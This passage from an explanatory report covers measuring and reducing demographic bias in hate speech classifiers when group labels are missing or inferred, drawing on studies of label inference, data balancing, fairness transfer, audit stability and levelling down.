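Developers can also infer the missing labels and then use a method that requires them. Take the earlier example of random errors, in which the inferred labels were right for 80% of the authors labelled A and 90% of those labelled B, and the measured false positive rates were 18% and 11%. The developer raises the cutoff for authors labelled A until their rate is also 11%. If this removes the same proportion of wrong flags for everyone with that label, the result is as follows:

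| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 7 points | 0 |
| True rate, group A | 20% | 15.6% |
| True rate, group B | 10% | 9.9% |
| True gap | 10 points | 5.7 points |

The developer's own audit now shows no gap, but more than half of the original gap remains. About 86 of group A's 200 authors are mislabeled and get no help, while about 29 members of group B benefit by accident.

Less complete labels can work better if they identify the cause of the mistakes. In the earlier dialect example, only half of group A writes in the dialect, and the classifier flags 30% of harmless posts in the dialect and 10% of other harmless posts. Lowering the rate for dialect posts to 10% closes the whole gap between groups, because the classifier already flagged harmless posts at that rate for the members of group A whom the proxy misses.

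Maronikolakis and colleagues tried balancing the Davidson corpus by inferred dialect and gender. They drew 3,000 tweets from each dialect and 1,750 from each gender, added 8,000 neutral tweets with neither label, and compared BERT's predictions with those after training on a random sample of the same size. The share of tweets classified as neutral changed as follows:

| Inferred group | Random sample | Balanced sample |
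|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 33.8% | 25.3% |
| Feminine | 27.7% | 25.4% |
| Standard American English | 53.1% | 54.3% |
| African American English | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Balancing the data removed the gender gap but not the dialect gap. The researchers suspect that biased annotation explains the remaining gap. This is plausible because nearly all the tweets in African American English were labelled offensive, and balancing kept the original proportions of neutral, offensive and hateful tweets. One drawback is that the gender gap closed mainly because BERT flagged more masculine tweets.

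Evidence from other fields suggests that inferred labels can do harm. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) found in simulations and three case studies that inferred labels can cause ranking algorithms designed to be fair to produce unfair results. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using such labels unless they are extremely accurate. *Hidden or Inferred* (Olulana and colleagues, 2024) found that training ranking systems on noisy inferred labels can increase bias. On image tasks, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that automatically derived group labels generally gave lower worst-group accuracy than true ones, though not in every case. The validation sets had only two examples per minority group, so the exceptions may be due to chance.

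A dataset can leave out a group even when every label is accurate, as when census tables have no category for it. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any division of a population into groups includes at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training was already an optimal solution for the remaining groups, so the fairness method offers nothing new, or the method has an optimal solution that serves the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. The proof doesn't identify the group or show that every omitted group suffers, but it does mean that protecting the groups in the dataset doesn't guarantee protection for anyone else.

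### Borrowing labels from a related task

A developer whose hate speech data lacks demographic labels may have them for another dataset. Aguirre and Dredze (2023), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, train one model on two tasks at once. The training penalises differences between demographic groups on the task that has group labels, and they report that this also makes the model fairer on the other task. They also combine two datasets with labels for different attributes, such as one for gender and one for race, to improve fairness for groups defined by both.

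For moderation, the second task could use posts whose authors had reported their race in a survey, so the developer would not have to guess it. These people need not have written anything hateful. But this approach would probably help only with biases the two tasks share. If the hate speech annotators had marked a dialect as offensive, the model would still have to reproduce their labels to do well on that task. The developer would also need demographic labels for some authors in the hate speech data to check whether the fairness had transferred.

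### What changed when an audit hid its labels

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits on US census data with four tasks, such as predicting income and employment. Each audit compared ordinary training with four ways of reducing bias by race and sex, then recommended one. Tomar hid some or all of the group labels and checked whether the recommendation changed. The results seem at first to suggest that missing labels matter little.

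When Tomar hid labels, the audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed more often, in 53.8%, when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed. The comparison is somewhat uneven because each rerun also drew a different sample of people, while hiding labels kept the sample the same.

With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, more than in the reruns. Part of that figure came from how the audit broke ties. Two of the bias reduction methods had no groups to work with, so they produced exactly the same model as ordinary training, and the audit chose between the identical models alphabetically. When Tomar counted them as one, the figure fell to 43.7%. This makes the audit's recommendation look more stable, but only because those two methods no longer had any effect.

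Tomar hid the labels only when training the model and adjusting its decisions, and always used everyone's true race and sex to evaluate the methods and choose among them. The study therefore offers some evidence that developers can train with incomplete labels if a separate evaluation has complete ones. It doesn't show that an audit can work without complete labels, and its data are census tables that contain no text.

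### Levelling down

A method can also close a gap without helping the disadvantaged group. In the example of 1,000 harmless posts, a developer could make the false positive rates equal by raising group B's from 10% to 20%. The classifier would wrongly flag 80 more posts, and group A would be no better off. Legal scholars and philosophers call this levelling down.

Tomar found an even worse result with the method that sets separate cutoffs for each group to satisfy equalized odds. It narrowed the gap between groups defined by race and sex together by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off group. Part of that loss arises because the method aimed for balanced accuracy, which counts both outcomes equally. Balanced accuracy still fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

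The cause is the requirement that every group have the same error rates. Changing cutoffs can't make a model better at telling the two outcomes apart for the group where it does this worst, so the method has to make results for the other groups worse, bringing them closer to that group's level. An auditor who looked only at the gap would call this a success, but would probably reject it after also looking at each group's accuracy. When this method narrowed a race or sex gap, accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary training in only 1.7% of cases.

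In tests on chest X-rays, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that erasing demographic information sometimes shrank gaps between groups, even to zero, because the model had become worse at diagnosis.

Reporting worst-group accuracy guards against levelling down, but an apparent gain can be due to chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) tested 36 alternative prompts for a language model that classified Civil Comments. The best prompt raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over toxic and harmless comments, by 1.9 points. Picking the best of 36 prompts would produce an average gain of 2.7 points even if none were really better.

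Worst-group accuracy can also hide a real improvement. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, which had started lowest, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend also tracking the group that started worst off, which is possible only if the test data record who belongs to it.
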